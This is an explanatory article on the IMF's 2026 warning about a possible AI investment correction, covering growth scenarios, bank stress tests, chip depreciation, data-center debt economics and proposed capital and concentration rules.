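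### The estimated cost by 2028

The IMF found that world growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower in the worst case, according to 凤凰网. Tom's Hardware reported that the IMF expects that a crash would reduce GDP, investment and consumption by 2028. Neither outlet reports how far the IMF assumed share prices would fall, an assumption that strongly affects the result.

The 1.3 points could be a reduction in the level of GDP, which is how the *World Economic Outlook* charts its scenarios' effects, or a reduction in one year's growth, as the press account describes. The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.4 percent in 2027. If it would otherwise grow at the same rate in 2028, taking 1.3 points off that year's growth alone would leave 2.1 percent. If slower growth over both years instead left GDP 1.3 percent below its expected level at the end of 2028, growth would average about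 2.7 percent a year.

Either result would be painful but milder than the downturns of 2009, after the financial crisis, and 2020, during the pandemic, when world output shrank. Some countries would also differ widely from the world average, and some of the exporters that depend most on AI could fall into recession.

The IMF measures the loss against a forecast in which the boom in AI demand already moderates, according to Kurtenbach. The 1.3 points are therefore the difference between a crash and a gentle slowdown, rather than between a crash and a continued boom.

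In January the IMF estimated that an AI correction would reduce growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The new figure is three times as large, but some of the increase may come from assuming a larger fall in prices rather than from the world economy becoming more vulnerable.

Central banks could soften the damage by cutting interest rates, and governments by spending more, but Vamvakidis and Wu warn that there is much less room to do so than in the past. Government debts are high, and the IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 percent in 2026. A central bank that is still fighting inflation may hesitate to cut rates when share prices fall.

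### The global bank stress test

Banks could lose money on loans to AI companies, on loans to funds that invested in AI, and on ordinary loans in the recession that might follow. The IMF's stress test estimates how much capital the world's banks would have left after a set of bad events. A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require capital to be at least a certain percentage of the bank's risk-adjusted assets.

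In the IMF's test, banks as a whole still had enough capital. But banks with 22 percent of global banking assets ended up below regulatory limits, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. The GFSR warned that the overall result might hide "pockets of weakness", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site.

The 22 percent is neither the percentage of banks that would fail nor the percentage of assets that banks would lose. A bank below the limit can still own more than it owes. For example, a bank with risk-adjusted assets of 1,000 and capital of 110 has a capital ratio of 11 percent, and its regulator might require 7 percent. If the bank loses 45, it has capital of 65 and risk-adjusted assets of 955, so its ratio drops to about 6.8 percent. It can still pay everyone, but it has to raise money from shareholders or shrink. To get back to 7 percent by shrinking alone,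 it would have to cut its remaining risk-adjusted assets by about 3 percent. If many banks did this together, businesses unconnected to AI would find it harder to borrow.

The 22 percent figure also does not measure the effect of AI alone. The IMF's scenario combined an energy price shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and an AI-led correction. Suppose the bank in the example lost 15 to the energy shock, 15 to higher bond yields and 15 to the AI correction. Together these losses push it below the limit, but any two of them would leave it with a ratio of about 8 percent. The bank would have passed without the AI correction, but it would also have passed if the AI correction had been the only shock, so it makes no sense to attribute a third of its failure to AI.

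When share prices fall, government bond yields often fall too, so the bonds that banks own gain value and offset some of their losses. The IMF's scenario is severe because it removes that protection by raising yields during the correction. It is still reasonable to test, because rising inflation pushed down share and bond prices together in 2022, and inflation was again a worry in 2026.

The rise from 18 to 22 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Each bank counts either fully or not at all, so the whole increase could come from a couple of the world's largest banks slipping from just above their limits to just below. The change may also reflect a harsher scenario, unless the IMF tested the banks against the same shocks in both years. The size of the weak banks' shortfalls would be more informative, since a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points is much easier to repair than one of 3 points.

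A bank that passes the test might still be in more danger than its result suggests. It may know exactly how much it has lent to data centers but have little idea how much a hedge fund it finances would lose if AI shares fell. US banks' loans to nonbanks, such as hedge funds, have grown 18 percent this year, according to the World Socialist Web Site, and the GFSR describes some banks' growing ties to nonbanks as a possible source of fragility. Vamvakidis and Wu say the banks that failed the test are also becoming more closely tied to nonbanks.

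### Losses without a default

Most of the damage in the IMF's worst case could happen even if every AI company repaid its lenders in full. Shareholders would lose money as soon as share prices fell, and those with margin loans might have to sell when prices were lowest. Households would spend less even if Meta and Oracle kept paying interest. A Korean memory chip maker would lose orders as soon as its customers decided to build fewer data centers.

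Atsi Sheth, Moody's chief credit officer, said the largest hyperscalers entered this period with plenty of cash, according to 凤凰网. That is a good reason to expect them to pay their debts, but the spending cuts that would protect their bondholders would also deepen the slump.

Banks could lose money even if no AI borrower defaults. In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos, which had used derivatives to make huge bets on a few companies' shares, could not meet its margin calls. Its banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse. None of the companies Archegos had bet on, such as the broadcaster ViacomCBS, had defaulted.

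Defaults by AI companies would add losses for bondholders, private credit funds and banks, and could prolong a slump if those lenders cut back on other loans. Past downturns suggest that lenders' losses can make a recession much worse. In the technology crash of 2000 to 2002, the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 78 percent and a number of telecommunications companies went bankrupt, but the US banking system remained largely sound and the recession of 2001 was mild. The recession was far deeper after 2008, when mortgage losses crippled banks.

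## Whether the returns can cover the debt

The IMF's worst case begins with AI companies earning less than investors expected, so the warning depends on their likely earnings. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are not enough to estimate those earnings because they include the benefits to everyone, not just to the borrowers.

### How users can gain while lenders lose

Suppose ten companies each own a data center that can supply 100 million hours of computing a year. Ten more data centers open, and the owners have to cut their price from $4 an hour to $2.50 to keep all twenty busy. Amounts in the table are in millions, except the price.

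| | Ten data centers | Twenty data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| Hours sold | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Customers' total spending | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Revenue of each owner | $400 | $250 |
| Running costs of each owner | $100 | $100 |
| Left for debt payments | $300 | $150 |
| Debt payments due | $200 | $200 |

Customers spend 25 percent more and get twice as much computing, so the industry's revenue grows, but every owner is $50 million short of what it owes each year.

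AI prices have fallen much further than in this example. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a December 2025 workshop, reports that the price of using certain leading models had dropped by more than 99 percent. After a 99 percent cut, a seller has to sell 100 times as much to earn the same revenue. Part of the drop reflects cheaper production, which lets a seller charge less without losing money, but a company that borrowed to buy older, less efficient chips has to match the new price without the lower costs.

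Users have usually received most of the benefit of new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that since 1948 American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations as profit above a normal return on investment. An industry that earns little above a normal return can still repay its lenders, but its shareholders will be disappointed if they paid for more, and the IMF's scenario starts with disappointed shareholders.

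AI can also bring in money for lenders without increasing what the economy produces. For example, a system that helps Meta win advertising from television companies gives Meta more money to pay its bondholders. Barhoumi and colleagues also warn that the advantages of size in computing and data could let a few companies take most of the market. That would help those companies' lenders, though it would harm customers.

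### Railroads, power grids and the internet

Georgieva compares AI with the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet because of the amount of money involved, and does not say that investors will fare the same way. The railroads show that users can do well even when lenders do badly. Between 1870 and the mid-1890s, the average American freight charge per ton-mile fell by more than half, although prices in general were falling too, and farmers and manufacturers could sell to distant markets. Yet after the panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of the country's track kept running trains but went into receivership, in which a court puts someone else in charge of an insolvent company.

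The IMF drew its own comparison with the internet boom in the technical annexes to its April report, which it published together as *Online Annex 1.1 Basis Trade Profitability* (2026). It wrote that dot-com revenue fell short because online shopping and advertising were not yet commercially mature. AI companies have an advantage because they already have many paying customers. But the annexes list several ways revenue could fall short again, including unstable pricing under intense competition, power shortages, and circular deals that make demand look stronger than it is.

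The comparison is weakest on how long the assets last. Railroad track and fiber-optic cable last for decades, so someone who bought them cheaply from a bankrupt owner could wait for demand to arrive. The IMF notes that investors in the dot-com period worried relatively little about equipment becoming obsolete. If demand for AI arrives five years late, the buildings and grid connections should still be useful, but many of the chips will need to be replaced, which will require new financing.

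### Half a percentage point a year

Georgieva wrote that AI could add "half a percentage point annually over the next decade" to world growth. Half a point a year compounds to

1.005^10 − 1 = 5.1 percent

so the world would produce about 5 percent more in the tenth year than it would have without AI.

The gain builds slowly, from 0.5 percent of output in the first year to 1.5 percent in the third. Over the decade, the extra output totals about 28 percent of one year's production, and only about a ninth of that comes in the first three years. Even if Georgieva is right, a company that borrows for five years to buy chips could therefore owe its last repayment before most of the gain appears.

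She links to IMF research for her essay's figures on jobs but gives no source for this estimate. The estimate is close to the middle of the range of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year that the IMF published in January 2026, which depends mainly on how quickly businesses adopt AI. It also matches the 0.5 percent a year that the IMF used for 2025 to 2030 in *Power Hungry*, a report on AI's energy use. According to TechCentral, the IMF judged in that report that the gains to world output were likely to outweigh the cost of the extra emissions.

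Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in the IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI*, modeled how AI's effects depend on each country's mix of industries, its preparedness, and its access to data and technology. According to an article published by RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, they found that world output rises by nearly 4 percent over ten years if productivity grows quickly and by 1.3 percent if it grows slowly, or roughly 0.4 and 0.13 percentage points a year. Both annual figures are below Georgieva's estimate. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are those of Cerutti and colleagues and not necessarily the IMF's.

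The estimates differ partly because the tasks AI cannot do limit how much it can raise output. If AI makes a company's staff twice as fast at tasks that take up a tenth of their time, output per hour rises by about 5 percent. If it does those tasks instantly, output per hour rises by about 11 percent, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Doubling speed on 40 percent of the work would raise output per hour by 25 percent. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore expect growth to depend more on the share of tasks that AI can automate than on how well it does each one. They also say growth could be much faster if AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself.

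Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said in April that "we don't yet see productivity gains at a macro level" from AI, as quoted in New Kerala's *AI Boom's Productivity Paradox*. The estimate could still be right, because half a point is small compared with the ordinary ups and downs of growth.

AI is also already raising growth through spending on hardware and software. Georgieva said on October 12 that the boom could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging economies, according to trend.at's *IWF-Chefin* (2026). These figures are similar to her estimate for the decade, but they mostly reflect countries selling chips and other hardware. The economist Marcello Estevão writes in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) that American output would have been markedly weaker without AI, and that investment in information-processing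 equipment and software grew 16.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

Constructing a data center counts as economic output in the year it happens, whether or not the center ever earns a profit. Strong growth during the construction boom is therefore weak evidence that the builders can repay their loans.

### When chips age faster than expected

Suppose a company pays $12 billion for chips that bring in $5 billion a year and cost $1.5 billion a year to run. It uses straight-line depreciation, which spreads the purchase price evenly over the years it expects to use the chips. In the last column, the company expects to use the chips for six years, but they become worthless after three. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

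| | Six-year life | Three-year life | Expected six years, got three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue minus running costs | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Yearly depreciation | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Yearly profit | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Write-off after year 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total profit over the chips' life | 9 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In the last case the company reports a healthy profit for three years and then a loss of $6 billion. Investors who value the company on its reported profits would not see the loss coming. The company has the same amount of cash in all three cases until the end of year 3, so a lender who demands full repayment within three years is much safer than one who lends for six.

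The IMF applied the same idea to ten hyperscalers in Box 1.4 of its April 2026 report. It divided the value of the companies' property and equipment by yearly depreciation, which gave an average life of about seven years. This average includes buildings, and the IMF wrote that advanced chips could become obsolete within two years. It then calculated what would happen to profits, debt and credit spreads if the average life were three years.

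The main calculation is simple enough to check. If *k* is the value of a company's equipment divided by its yearly revenue, then

fall in profit margin = *k* × (1 / new life − 1 / old life)

The IMF put *k* at 46 percent for the ten companies together. Cutting the equipment's life from seven years to three lowers the margin by 0.46 × (1/3 − 1/7), or 8.8 percentage points, close to the IMF's result of more than 9 points. Each further year removed lowers the margin by more, from about 1 point for the cut from seven years to six to nearly 8 points for the cut from three to two. In a harsher case, in which the companies' equipment was worth as much as their yearly revenue, a three-year life eliminated their operating profit.

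To calculate the debt, the IMF assumed that the companies would replace their obsolete equipment and borrow all the extra money they needed. Under those assumptions, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion, and the price of insurance against their default would rise by around 0.6 percentage points a year on average. At the time of the calculation, that price ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points a year.

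The last figure comes from a model based on Robert Merton's work in the 1970s, in which a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts on a set date. A shorter equipment life lowers the return on the assets, so their value grows more slowly and is more likely to end up below the debt. The model turns that probability into a credit spread:

spread = −(1 / *T*) × ln(1 − loss if default occurs × probability of default)

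where *T* is the number of years. If lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, a 5 percent chance of default over five years gives a spread of about 0.6 points, and a 10 percent chance gives about 1.2 points. The increase in the IMF's scenario is thus roughly what lenders would ask for if the chance of default rose from 5 to 10 percent. (Spreads also include a reward for taking risk, so the real chance of default would be lower.)

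The IMF used the box to illustrate a business risk that it said had no "first order implications for financial stability", and did not try to forecast defaults. It noted that owners could give old chips less demanding work, that newer chips might earn more, and that companies could issue shares instead of borrowing.

A three-year life is also too short for buildings and power equipment, which last much longer than chips. If 60 percent of the equipment lasted three years and the rest lasted 20, the average life would be about four and a half years and the margin would fall by 3.5 points instead of 9. But the calculation uses balance sheets from the end of 2025, and the companies have since bought far more equipment. If *k* has risen to 60 percent, the three-year scenario would reduce the margin by more than 11 points.

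### Revenue, orders and adoption

AI developers' revenue has grown fast from a low base. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2023. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had committed to spend $1.4 trillion over about eight years, which averages $175 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue would have to rise almost ninefold from its 2025 level to match that. This would take two years if revenue kept tripling every year, but more than five if it grew by 50 percent a year.

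Cloud companies were also growing quickly. The table shows what they reported for the last quarter of 2025, which for Oracle ended in November. Microsoft's and Oracle's backlogs of signed orders include some business other than cloud computing.

| Company | Growth in cloud infrastructure sales over a year | Backlog ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 39% | 625 |
| Oracle | 68% | 523 |
| Amazon | 24% | 244 |
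| Alphabet | 48% | 240 |

The four backlogs total $1.6 trillion, but they depend heavily on OpenAI. Microsoft said that about 45 percent of its backlog came from OpenAI, and press reports put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at around $300 billion. Together, the two make up more than a third of the total. How much of the backlogs the companies actually collect therefore depends partly on OpenAI's own revenue.

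Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026. By a rough calculation, these borrowers would need to earn about $128 billion a year after running costs to recover that sum over seven years with a 5.5 percent return, or $271 billion a year to recover it over three. These amounts cover only the equipment bought in 2026, and spending at the same rate in 2027 would double them.

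World output is roughly $120 trillion, so Georgieva's estimate of half a percentage point is worth $600 billion in the first year. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year and their equipment lasted seven years, they would need to collect about a fifth of AI's total benefit to the world economy in each of the first seven years. If the equipment lasted three years, they would need 45 percent in each of the first three. The comparison is imperfect because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI and many other companies are investing too. But it suggests that the half-point estimate, even if correct, leaves little room for the price cuts that would spread the benefits to users.

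Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than the technology is improving. AI models can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and buyers want more computing power than the cloud companies can supply. Yet only a minority of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys. The share is highest in the information sector, which includes software and publishing firms. The surveys count all businesses equally, whatever their size, so they understate how much of the economy's work is done in firms that use AI.

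In McKinsey's November 2025 survey, *The state of AI in 2025*, 39 percent of respondents reported that AI had any effect on their company's operating profit, and most of those attributed less than 5 percent of that profit to AI. Competition may hide some gains. For example, a law firm that uses AI to work faster and then lowers its fees becomes more productive without becoming more profitable. Still, the result matters to lenders because a company that sees little or no effect on its profit has less reason to increase its spending on AI.

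Barhoumi and colleagues attribute slow adoption mostly to uncertain regulation, compliance costs, organizational inertia and lack of trust in the models. Better models do little to remove most of these obstacles. The researchers also point out that interest rates could rise if investors came to expect very fast growth from AI. Borrowers would then pay more to refinance their debts before that growth arrived.

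### The case that the IMF is too worried

Anders Persson, a bond investor at the asset manager Nuveen, argued in March, before the IMF's warning, that today's borrowers are far stronger than those of the dot-com boom, which were "basically startup companies". Many of those companies had no free cash flow and some had no revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune added that even a serious misuse of money would not threaten the solvency of companies like Alphabet or Microsoft. Persson's argument is a good reason to doubt that the largest hyperscalers will default.

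Persson's comparison is a weaker answer to the IMF, which is mainly concerned with what happens when AI share prices fall and less creditworthy companies lose their funding. It also covers only some of the borrowers. Oracle's credit rating was two steps above junk in March, and neoclouds and AI developers are more like the startups of 1999 than like Microsoft. Even the strongest hyperscalers have borrowed much more since he spoke.

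Optimists can also argue that the IMF underestimates AI. If AI makes research much faster, demand for computing could exceed anything in the IMF's models, and today's data centers would look cheap. The growth in developers' revenue makes this plausible. But rapid progress can help or hurt lenders, because it creates new uses for AI and also makes existing chips obsolete sooner. A lender to Nebius, for example, needs AI to improve fast enough to fill the company's data centers, but not so fast that its chips stop earning money before it has repaid the loan.

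### The case that the IMF is too mild

Gita Gopinath, the IMF's former second-in-command, wrote in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She estimated that lower consumer spending alone would cut US growth by two percentage points. In the IMF's October 2026 worst case, world growth falls by up to 1.3 points, including the effects of canceled investment.

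The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Gopinath's two points apply to the United States, which the IMF also expects to suffer most, and she assumed a repeat of one of the worst stock market falls in modern history. Her calculation is better read as an estimate of the damage such a fall could do than as a prediction that one will happen.

Other critics think the companies' finances are weaker than they look. The investor Paul Kedrosky has objected to the low equity, around 8 to 10 percent, in data center deals such as Meta's Hyperion. With so little equity, lenders start to lose money once a data center's value falls by about a tenth. Meta's guarantee covers some of that loss for Hyperion, so the criticism applies more strongly to projects without one.

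Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, claimed in November 2025 that hyperscalers would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they assumed their chips would last too long. Nvidia replied that its customers' assumptions of four to six years matched experience, and that chips it had introduced in 2020 were still busy. This is good evidence against the claim that chips become worthless in two or three years. But a busy chip can still earn much less than its buyer expected, so the rents owners can charge for four-year-old chips would be a better test of Burry's claim.

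## The advice to contain leverage

The IMF gave policymakers three priorities in October 2026: put government debt on a sustainable path, limit financial leverage and strengthen cyber defenses. On the second, Vamvakidis and Wu say authorities should limit leverage and liquidity mismatches in AI, private credit and other nonbank sectors. They name two tools, sectoral capital requirements and concentration requirements on banks' exposures to these sectors. An exposure is anything on which a bank could lose money, such as a loan, a bond or an unused credit line.

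The IMF's published summary proposes no percentages and does not define the AI sector. 耿 and 刘 add that the IMF wants policymakers to focus on resilience, transparency and preparedness.

A year earlier, the IMF's *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025) had given more detail on nonbanks. It recommended that countries strengthen bank capital by fully adopting Basel III, the internationally agreed rules for banks. It also pointed to Britain and Australia, where regulators had begun stress tests that cover banks and nonbanks together. Those tests had exposed a need for better data and closer coordination between authorities.

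The IMF estimates that roughly 10 percent of US banks and 30 percent of European banks would take a substantial hit to their capital if nonbanks drew all their credit lines, according to Pakistan Today's *IMF warns of rising odds of ‘disorderly’ global market correction*. Nonbanks are unlikely to draw everything at once, so the estimates are an upper limit. But they suggest that a regulator who looks only at banks' direct loans to AI companies will miss part of the risk.

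### Acting before a shock

High debt and inflation leave governments and central banks less able to soften a crash than they were during much of the past two decades, according to the GFSR passage in Santander's *International Monetary Fund*.

Curcio (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Resilience, IMF Warns of Rising Debt*, reported that, according to IMF officials, the world's public debt is heading toward 100 percent of GDP by the end of the decade, and yields on G7 government bonds have risen by about 1.2 percentage points since the end of February.

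Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP and refinances an eighth of its debt each year. If yields rise by 1.2 percentage points, its annual interest bill grows by 0.15 percent of GDP in the first year and by 1.2 percent of GDP after eight years. If it then borrows another 5 percent of GDP at 5 percent interest to fight a recession, the interest on that new debt is 0.25 percent of GDP a year. But if the extra borrowing makes investors nervous and pushes yields up by another half point, the increase will eventually cost about 0.5 percent of GDP a year, twice the interest on the new debt.

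Central banks have a similar problem. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.1 percent in 2027, only slightly below 2026, according to 金融界. Speaking in Bangkok on October 16, Georgieva urged central banks to keep policy restrictive where inflation persists. She said the ability to maneuver was "impaired by a heavy load of public debt", according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

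An AI correction would reduce spending and so help lower inflation, giving central banks more freedom than today's forecasts suggest. They could not count on this if energy prices jumped at the same time. Prevention also shifts costs from taxpayers to bank shareholders, who put up extra money during the boom so that a public rescue is less likely afterward.

### Capital requirements for one sector

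Regulators give each type of loan a risk weight, and a riskier loan gets a higher one. A bank must then hold

required capital = loan × risk weight × required capital ratio

If the required capital ratio is 10 percent and the risk weight is 100 percent, a $100 million loan requires $10 million of capital. Raising the weight to 150 percent raises the requirement to $15 million. A sectoral capital requirement applies such an increase only to loans to one industry.

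The extra $5 million lets the bank survive larger losses. Suppose it has $100 million of AI loans and loses 60 cents on each dollar that defaults. Capital of $10 million covers defaults on a sixth of the loans, and $15 million covers defaults on a quarter.

The effect on the borrower is small. If the bank pays 5 percent on its deposits and debt, and its shareholders expect 12 percent, replacing $5 million of debt with shareholders' money costs the bank $350,000 a year. To recover that, it would need to raise the interest rate on the loan by 0.35 percentage points. A neocloud that borrowed $1 billion would then pay about $3.5 million more in the first year, which is unlikely to stop it from buying chips. A sectoral capital requirement is therefore better at protecting banks than at slowing a boom, unless banks are already short of capital.

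Switzerland tried this on home loans in 2013, when it made banks hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of the risk-weighted value of their mortgages. The economist Christoph Basten found that banks with little spare capital and those that specialised in mortgages raised their rates more than competitors. The measure thus moved some lending toward stronger banks.

Raising the risk weight on AI loans is more precise than raising capital requirements generally. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, which include $50 billion of AI loans with a weight of 100 percent. Raising that weight to 150 percent adds $2.5 billion to its required capital. Raising the general ratio to 10.25 percent would add the same amount, but it would also give the bank a reason to charge small businesses and home buyers more.

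Some data center loans already carry a high risk weight, because Basel III assigns 150 percent to many loans for buying land and constructing commercial property. A regulator would need to decide whether an AI surcharge adds to that weight or replaces it.

### Limits on one borrower and on a sector

Concentration limits cap how much a bank can have at risk with one borrower or one group of connected borrowers. The Basel large-exposure limit is generally 25 percent of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money.

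Borrowers can be connected because one controls the other or because one depends on the other economically. For larger exposures, a bank has to check for economic dependence, and one sign is that a company gets at least half its revenue from another. CoreWeave relied so heavily on Microsoft in 2024 that it would have met that test. A bank could still treat the two separately if it convinced its supervisor that CoreWeave could replace Microsoft's business. So the existing limit can cover some of the ties that circular deals create, but only those between a bank's own borrowers.

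A limit on lending to any one borrower doesn't stop a bank from lending to many borrowers that could all fail for the same reason. A bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital could lend $20 billion to each of six unconnected AI companies without breaking the limit. If AI disappointed and the bank lost 20 percent of the $120 billion, it would lose $24 billion, almost a quarter of its capital. With a sector limit of 50 percent of capital, it could lend the six companies only $50 billion in total, and the same loss rate would cost it $10 billion.

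American banks' experience with commercial property suggests that sector concentration is dangerous. In 2006 US regulators told banks to expect closer scrutiny if their construction loans reached 100 percent of their capital, or if their commercial property loans reached 300 percent and had grown fast. Keith Friend, Harry Glenos and Joseph Nichols later found that 23 percent of the banks that had exceeded both thresholds failed in the downturn, compared with 0.5 percent of those that had exceeded neither. Banks that lend heavily to one sector may be careless in other ways, so concentration was probably not the only cause. Many banks stayed above the thresholds despite the guidance, so scrutiny alone may achieve little.

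Once a bank reaches a hard limit, it cannot lend more even to a sound company that needs to refinance, whereas under a capital requirement it can still lend if it has enough shareholder capital. In 2018 France barred its biggest banks from lending more than 5 percent of their capital to any one highly indebted large company. In 2023 it replaced the limit with an extra capital requirement on loans above the 5 percent mark. A regulator could use the same design for AI and demand extra capital only once a bank's total AI lending passed a set share of its capital.

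### Where bank rules do not apply

Banks provide only part of the money. International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) describes a network of hyperscalers, banks, insurers, project companies, private credit firms and institutional investors. The table compares the main channels.

| Source of money | Effect of capital and concentration rules for banks | Other possible tools |
|---|---|---|
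| Bank loans to neoclouds and data center companies | Direct | Loan-level reporting to supervisors |
| Private credit funds that borrow from banks | Only on the bank's loan to the fund | Limits on the fund's own borrowing, slower withdrawals |
| Hedge funds and other investors who borrow to buy shares | Only on banks that lend to them | Higher minimum margins |
| Insurers and funds that buy bonds | None | Capital rules for insurers, limits on fund holdings |
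| Suppliers that buy shares in their customers | None | Disclosure of linked investments and orders |

The largest gap is in the bond market. If an American insurer buys an Alphabet bond, a higher risk weight for banks affects neither the insurer nor Alphabet. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bond issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The IMF's figure is 10 percent, but the two institutions may count different companies and bonds.

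That gap is less worrying than its size suggests, because hyperscalers are the borrowers most likely to repay. The bank rules would affect neoclouds and data center developers more, and these are riskier. Private credit is the hardest case, since it lends to the weaker borrowers and bank rules affect it only indirectly.

### When lending moves to nonbanks

Tougher bank rules can push loans to lenders the rules do not cover. Under US rules, a bank's loan to a private credit fund's lending vehicle can have a risk weight as low as 20 percent if other investors take the first losses. The table assumes a 10 percent capital ratio and a $100 million loan to a data center. In the second case, a fund makes the loan with $30 million from its investors and $70 million from a bank.

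| | Bank's capital before an AI surcharge | Bank's capital with a 150% weight on direct loans |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lends $100 million directly | $10 million | $15 million |
| Bank lends $70 million to the fund | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

The surcharge makes lending through the fund more attractive. The bank is safer when it lends this way, because the data center loan would have to lose 30 percent of its value before the bank lost anything. But an AI correction could still hurt the bank if several funds had losses that large, and it would hold very little capital against its loans to them. The IMF's advice deals with this by covering exposures to private credit as well as to AI. If the regulator also raised the risk weight on the fund loan to 50 percent, the bank would need $3.5 million in capital.

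Something similar happened after US regulators issued guidance in 2013 to discourage banks from making very risky loans to indebted companies. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that banks eventually cut back, but nonbanks took over some of the business and borrowed more from banks.

Moving loans out of banks can still be an improvement. If a pension fund lends its own money for 15 years and the data center fails, pensioners lose some savings, but nobody can start a run on the fund and no bank has to cut lending elsewhere. The danger returns when a nonbank borrows heavily or lets its investors withdraw their money quickly.

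Limits on withdrawals deal with the second problem. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of assets, including $50 million in cash, and its borrowers repay $40 million each quarter. Investors ask to withdraw $150 million. The fund's cash and the first quarter's repayments cover $90 million, so it must sell loans to raise the other $60 million. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $75 million of loans, and the investors who stay bear the $15 million loss. Each investor therefore has a reason to leave before the others. A limit of $50 million a quarter would let the fund pay the full $150 million over three quarters without selling any loans.

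A limit on withdrawals can alarm investors when a fund first uses it. They are less likely to be surprised if the fund told them from the start that the investment was long-term.

### Disclosure by suppliers and tenants

Lending rules don't apply when a hyperscaler buys shares in an AI developer. Investors could judge the risk better if suppliers reported how much of their backlog comes from customers they have invested in, and how much of that those customers can cancel. Regulators could require this disclosure without deciding whether circular deals are good or bad.

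Leases and guarantees need the same treatment. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS bulletin, found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements pay for a rising share of AI investment. *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet The Paper, reported a Federal Reserve figure of about $3 trillion for future leases and guarantees that support data center construction. That is about three times Moody's estimate of the largest hyperscalers' future rent, but the Federal Reserve figure is more recent, includes guarantees and may cover more companies. Without standard reporting, it is hard to tell how much of the difference reflects new commitments.

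Disclosure makes lenders aware of a danger but does not force them to act, and each may hope to sell before the others do. It is still the cheapest measure, and regulators need much of the same information before they can set a sensible limit on lending.

### Deciding what counts as an AI loan

A bank cannot hold extra capital against AI loans until a regulator defines which loans count. The Federal Reserve has put the largest US bank holding companies' AI exposure at close to $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total includes large technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities. It is a useful measure of how far AI finance could affect banks, but it would be a poor basis for a capital requirement because some of these borrowers could repay their loans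 from other business, such as Microsoft's office software or a utility's household electricity sales.

The amount of extra capital required can vary several-fold depending on the definition. Suppose a bank has lent $15 billion to data center companies and neoclouds, $15 billion to hyperscalers, $10 billion to private credit funds and $10 billion to utilities. With a 10 percent capital ratio, raising the risk weight by 50 percentage points would require $0.75 billion of extra capital under the narrowest definition and $2.5 billion under the widest.

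A wide definition would put the same surcharge on safe and risky loans, which could push a bank toward the riskier ones because they pay more interest. Borrowers could avoid a narrow definition by restructuring their debt. If the rule covered only companies that own a single data center, for example, a hyperscaler could borrow the money itself and keep the data center on its own balance sheet. That might be a good outcome, since the debt would be visible and a stronger company would owe it.

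Regulators could instead look at how the bank expects to be repaid. A loan might count as an AI loan if most of the repayment depends on selling AI computing power, and the surcharge might apply only to the part that no signed contract covers. In the earlier example of a chip-backed loan, a neocloud that borrowed $1 billion might still owe $458 million when its customer's contract ends. A 50-point increase in the risk weight would then require about $23 million of extra capital instead of $50 million, and the neocloud could reduce that further by signing a longer contract. This would take more work than sorting loans by industry, and supervisors would have to check that the customer could pay.

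### The cost to useful investment

Critics of such limits can point out that AI investment has supported growth through an energy shock, as the IMF says. If a rule stopped a data center that would have earned a good return, customers would lose the benefit of it and the economy would grow more slowly.

This objection is fairly weak against capital requirements. An extra 0.35 percentage points of interest would stop only projects that were barely worth doing. Hyperscalers pay for much of their investment from their own cash, and companies that want to invest more can sell shares. A rule against excessive borrowing still allows the investment but makes owners risk more of their own money.

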